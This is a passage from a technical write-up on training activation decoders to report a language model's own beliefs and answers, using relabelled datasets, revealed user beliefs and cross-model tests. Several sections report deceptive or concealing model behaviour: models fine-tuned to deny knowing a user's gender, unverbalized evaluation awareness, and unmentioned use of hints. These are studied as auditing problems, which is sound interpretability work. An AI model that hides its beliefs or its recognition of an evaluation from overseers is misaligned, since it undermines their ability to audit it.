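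| Missed words | The same for every decoder | The constant-property problem is an inference |

The Qwen3-8B results are the best evidence that converted examples help a decoder to report facts from the target model's weights, even though none of those examples has an answer that depends on the target. One explanation is that sorting reviews and news stories teaches the decoder to connect a question with an injected vector, and that this skill carries over to facts that no text contains. Researchers could check this with little effort by running the fixed-reply test on the decoder proposed earlier, which uses context prediction in place of the converted examples, and seeing whether the 68 percent figure changes.

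## Making the answer depend on the model

A small change to the conversion script makes the answers depend on the target model. The script prompts the model with a question about each text and records the model's answer in place of the human label.

### Relabelling with the model's own answers

CommonClaim includes the false statement that platypuses are not venomous. The script gives the target model this statement followed by "Is this true? Answer yes or no", and calculates the model's yes-score (the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No"). If the score is positive, the script pairs the statement's activations with the question "Does the model think this is true?" and the answer "Yes", even though the human label is "No".

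Putting the question after the statement lets the statement's activations and the model's answer come from the same run. Attention covers only earlier positions, so a later question can't change those activations. Worked examples, a common way to get a model to answer in the right format, would change the activations if placed before the statement.

When the score is close to zero, a slight rewording can reverse the answer, so the label is mostly noise. The script should also ask the model whether the statement is false, and keep only the items where the two answers are consistent.

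*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses a similar score for the opposite purpose. It trains its spam probes only on emails for which the target model knows the right answer, reasoning that a probe should detect a property of the model, not factual accuracy. This removes the emails where an accurate report of the model's state would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the human label, but it also removes every email that could show whether a probe tracks the model's answer or the correct one.

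### Scoring the disagreements

Suppose a test has 1,000 true/false statements and the target model gets 100 of them wrong. One decoder gives the true answer 95 percent of the time, and another gives the target model's answer 95 percent of the time. Scored against the human labels, the first decoder gets 95 percent. The second is correct on 855 of the 900 statements the model gets right. On the other 100, it repeats the model's mistake 95 times and is correct on only 5, so its total is 860, or 86 percent.

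| Decoder | Human labels, all 1,000 | Model's answers, all 1,000 | Model's answers, the 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth | 95% | 86% | 5% |
| Follows the model | 86% | 95% | 95% |

The model-following decoder disagrees with the human labels on 140 examples, and on 95 of these it correctly reports the target model's answer. Training on human labels penalises those correct reports and pushes the decoder to behave like the truth-following one.

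Scoring the disagreements separately makes the difference obvious. In the overall scores it is much smaller. If d is the share of items on which the model and the human label differ, and a is the share of those on which the decoder matches the model, then for a yes/no question

score against model's answers − score against human labels = d(2a − 1)

With d = 0.1 and a = 0.95, the gap is 9 points. If the target model were wrong on only 1 percent of the statements, the gap would be at most 1 point, and most tests are too small to detect a gap that small.

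Relabelling alone also does little to change a decoder in training, because it can still get 90 percent of the items right by answering with the truth. Training only on items where the model's answer disagrees with the truth would be worse, since a decoder could get them all right by reversing the truth. The set needs equal numbers of all four combinations of true or false statement and "Yes" or "No" from the model, so that knowing whether a statement is true doesn't help predict the model's answer. If the 100 mistakes are split evenly between true and false statements, this leaves 50 of each combination, or 200 of the original 1,000 items. Building 48,000 examples this way, each from a different statement, would take 240,000 statements.

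Harder statements produce more disagreements, and the *Geometry of Truth* statements are easy by design. But harder statements also tend to have more wrong human labels. If another 20 statements have wrong labels and the target model answers all of them correctly, the disagreements rise to 120. The truth-following decoder then matches the model on about 24 of them, or 20 percent instead of 5. However, checking 120 items by hand doesn't take long.

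### Asking what the model will do next

A label can also come from what the target model goes on to write. *Building Better Activation Oracles* uses this approach to replace the system-prompt questions of Pan and colleagues. The procedure is:

1. The target model writes out its reasoning on a problem.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits this reasoning into an earlier and a later part.
3. Sonnet writes a question about the later part. Its instructions ask for a question that is hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations at that text.
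4. The decoder receives activations from the earlier part and trains to give an answer that fits the later part.

For example, the earlier part might end just after the model calculates a total, and the question might be whether the model goes on to check it.

Replacing only the system-prompt questions with this dataset raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, averaged over three training runs. The complete new recipe reached 0.435. The gain from the replacement is evidence that better conversational data helps, but it doesn't show that relabelling film reviews or true/false statements would help, because the converted classification datasets stayed the same.

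It is also unclear which feature of the new data helped, because the text changed from chat messages to reasoning and a newer model wrote the questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the web text used for context prediction with the target model's own reasoning, and the score rose only to 0.274. The source of the text may therefore explain some, but not all, of the gain.

Both requirements in Sonnet's instructions depend on Sonnet's judgement, and the same paper warns that language models aren't very good at writing or judging questions for decoders. One test is to give a model the earlier text without the activations and discard the questions it can answer. That test alone would favour unanswerable questions, so a second test should have the target model continue from the same point ten times. If it checks its total in nine of the continuations, the activations plausibly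 reflect a tendency to do so. If it checks in five, the outcome depended on chance after that point, so the decoder can only guess.

AObench also includes a test that starts from a labelled dataset, MMLU, which is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The test interrupts the target model partway through its reasoning on a question, and the decoder has to predict which option the model would choose if it had to answer at once. This would be easy to turn into training data by asking "Would the model choose B if it stopped here?", with one of the other options as the swapped label. The exam's answer key would no longer determine the correct response, but a decoder could still score well by solving the exam questions. If the model's forced answers were right 75 percent of the time, such a decoder could score 75 percent. The wrong forced answers are again the informative ones, as long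 as the reasoning before the interruption doesn't already name the option.

### What the model assumes about its user

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, built labels from the assumptions a model makes about its user. They call these assumptions revealed beliefs because they infer them from the model's responses. For instance, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user lives in Japan. A second language model reads the responses and identifies the assumption.

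To make training data, Choi and colleagues put a fact about the user in the instructions, such as that the user exercises a few times a month. The user then asks something to which the fact is relevant, such as how many calories to eat per day. The decoder receives activations only from the user's question, which doesn't mention exercise. Choi and colleagues kept an item only if the target model's responses reflected the fact, and reflected it more than responses generated without the instructions. The comparison is needed because models assume some facts by default, such as that a user is American. For Llama-3.1-8B, they kept 78,964 of 399,232 items, or about 20 percent.

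This filter removes the disagreements from training, so they appear only in testing. The most useful test uses PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had answered a survey about themselves. The decoder matched the person's gender 61 percent of the time and the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same conversations, and nearly all the answers are "male" or "female", the 12-point gap comes entirely from conversations where the model's belief differed from the person's gender. These must make up at least 12 percent of the total. If they made up 30 percent, the decoder matched the model's belief in 70 percent of them.

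The decoder also predicted the model's belief better than a linear probe trained on the participants' actual gender. This supports the worry that training on human labels teaches the wrong thing, though the probe received far less information, only the last five vectors of the prompt. However, decoders trained on Pan and colleagues' general questions, which had not been filtered against the model's behaviour, did about as well on PRISM. A decoder may therefore not need labels checked against the model to predict what the model believes.

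An intervention gives better evidence that these decoders respond to the model's state. In one example, the user writes about eating kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. Choi and colleagues amplified a handful of neurons (units in the network) that influence whether the model treats a user as French. As they increased the strength, the model's answers shifted towards France and the decoder's answers followed fairly closely, although the text hadn't changed. The decoder had not been trained on altered activations. It could still have reacted to the extra activity as if the text had mentioned France, so the result shows that the decoder tracks the change but doesn't show how the decoder interprets it.

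### Explanations of the model's own computations

Experiments on the target model can also supply labels that don't depend on which answer is correct. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions and ran the target model with and without it. They then trained another model, the explainer, to predict whether removing the hint would change the target model's answer, and what the new answer would be. In a related task, they replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded how the target model's output changed.

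The table shows how often each explainer predicted the whole result correctly when the target model was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing an activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Li, Guo and colleagues interpret the gap between the two trained explainers as privileged access, meaning that a model can explain its own computations better than another model can. But in the hint task the explainer receives the question as text and no activations. A copy of the target model can answer the exam question much as the target would, so it doesn't need to inspect anything.

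Compatibility between the explainer and the target model seems to matter too. In a third task, the explainer received a vector and had to describe what kind of text would produce it. On ordinary activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of that model scored 49.7 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, nearly as high as the copy. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Much of the copy's advantage may therefore come from receiving vectors in a familiar form.

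*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) combines these approaches by training an assistant first to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and then to answer Choi and colleagues' questions about users. The paper reports that the assistant detects when a model has used a hint that its output doesn't mention. A dataset labelled from the model's own explanations would mislabel those cases.

### The cost of labels for one model

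Researchers can reuse human labels for a new target model, but they have to collect the model's own answers again. Choi and colleagues generated two responses for each item and asked the judging model up to ten questions about each response. For 399,232 items, that is about 800,000 responses and as many as 8 million judgements. A yes/no question about a short statement takes far less compute, since it needs only one run of the target model.

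Labels from a closely related model may sometimes be good enough. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of similar models' predictions. The trained models' explanations were often more faithful to their own behaviour than to that of the models they had learned from, but only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behaviour. This result may not apply to a separate decoder, because these models were explaining themselves. An auditor also usually wants to know where a fine-tuned model departs from the original, which is where labels taken from the original are most likely to be wrong.

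### When the stated answer is not the model's state

Relabelling assumes that the model's answer reflects what its activations represent. The secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues tested violate this assumption, because fine-tuning taught them to deny knowing the user's gender. A decoder trained on their answers would learn to repeat the denial.

Ordinary models can cause the same problem. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B directly for the gender of PRISM users, it was right 26 percent of the time in free-form answers and 6 percent of the time in multiple-choice ones, compared with 47 percent for the decoder, probably because it was declining to say. Indirect questions avoid refusals but can introduce bias. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama-3.1 models almost always made the main character female. Choi and colleagues found only two prompts that worked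 for gender on the 8B model and none for the 70B model.

Asking a model about a belief can also create that belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of evaluations when asked afterwards but mentioned being evaluated without being asked in only 2.3 percent of cases. The model may have noticed many of the evaluations without mentioning them, or it may have recognised them only when asked.

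To get a label without asking the model for one, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to discuss the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in under 1 percent of responses when the instructions said that the task was not an evaluation, which suggests that it tracks the idea of an evaluation. An Activation Oracle trained on the original model predicted the sign with a median AUC of 0.632 over four benchmarks, using the best of 18 ways of reading its answers. With the oracle's training switched off, the best of the same 18 methods reached 0.580. The training helped a little, but the oracle was still far from reliable at predicting the sign.

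A truth probe doesn't require the model to say anything, but it may be a poor substitute for the model's answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also usually learn from human labels, which would bring back the original problem.

### When the text predicts the model's mistakes

Even when labels from the target model are accurate, a decoder may not need the model's state to predict them. Language models tend to make predictable mistakes, such as repeating popular misconceptions, and a decoder can learn which kinds of statement the target model gets wrong. In an extreme case from the section-sign experiment, every prompt in one benchmark began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

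*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a way to predict errors without any activations from the model that made them. A second model reads the prompt x and the first model's answer, whose T tokens are y₁ to y_T, and calculates

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_v(y_t | x, y_<t))

where p_v is the probability that the second model assigns to each token. If it gives every token a probability of 0.5, the result is 2; at 0.1, it is 10. A high value means that the second model finds the answer surprising, which may indicate a mistake. To the extent that this works, another model can identify the errors from the text.

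*Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a way to separate the two sources of information. It trains one probe on a model's own activations and others on different models' activations, then compares the first probe with the best of the others. It also examines the questions on which each pair of models disagrees, because the outside model's activations are less informative there.

A similar test for a decoder would train text-only models on the same relabelled items, including a copy of the target model and a model from a different family. If the model from the other family matches the decoder on the disagreements, the mistakes were predictable from the text. If only the copy does, the answer depends on the target model's weights, but anyone with those weights could get it without the activations.

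A stricter test uses two versions of the target model and keeps only the statements to which they give opposite answers. The decoder receives activations from each version in turn. Any method that uses only the text makes the same prediction for both versions, so it is right about one and wrong about the other, and scores exactly 50 percent. Each version should answer "Yes" to half of the remaining statements, or the decoder could score well just by recognising which version the activations came from.

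If each version were wrong on 10 percent of 1,000 statements, and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent, or 180 statements. The real number would be lower because related models share many mistakes. Fine-tuning the two versions to give opposite answers to a few hundred obscure statements would create more disagreements, although beliefs trained in this way may be easier to detect than ordinary ones. If the models disagreed on 200 statements, there would be 400 answers to predict, one from each model per statement, and guessing would usually score between 45 and 55 percent. A decoder that scored 70 percent would have to be using something in the activations that differs between the two models.
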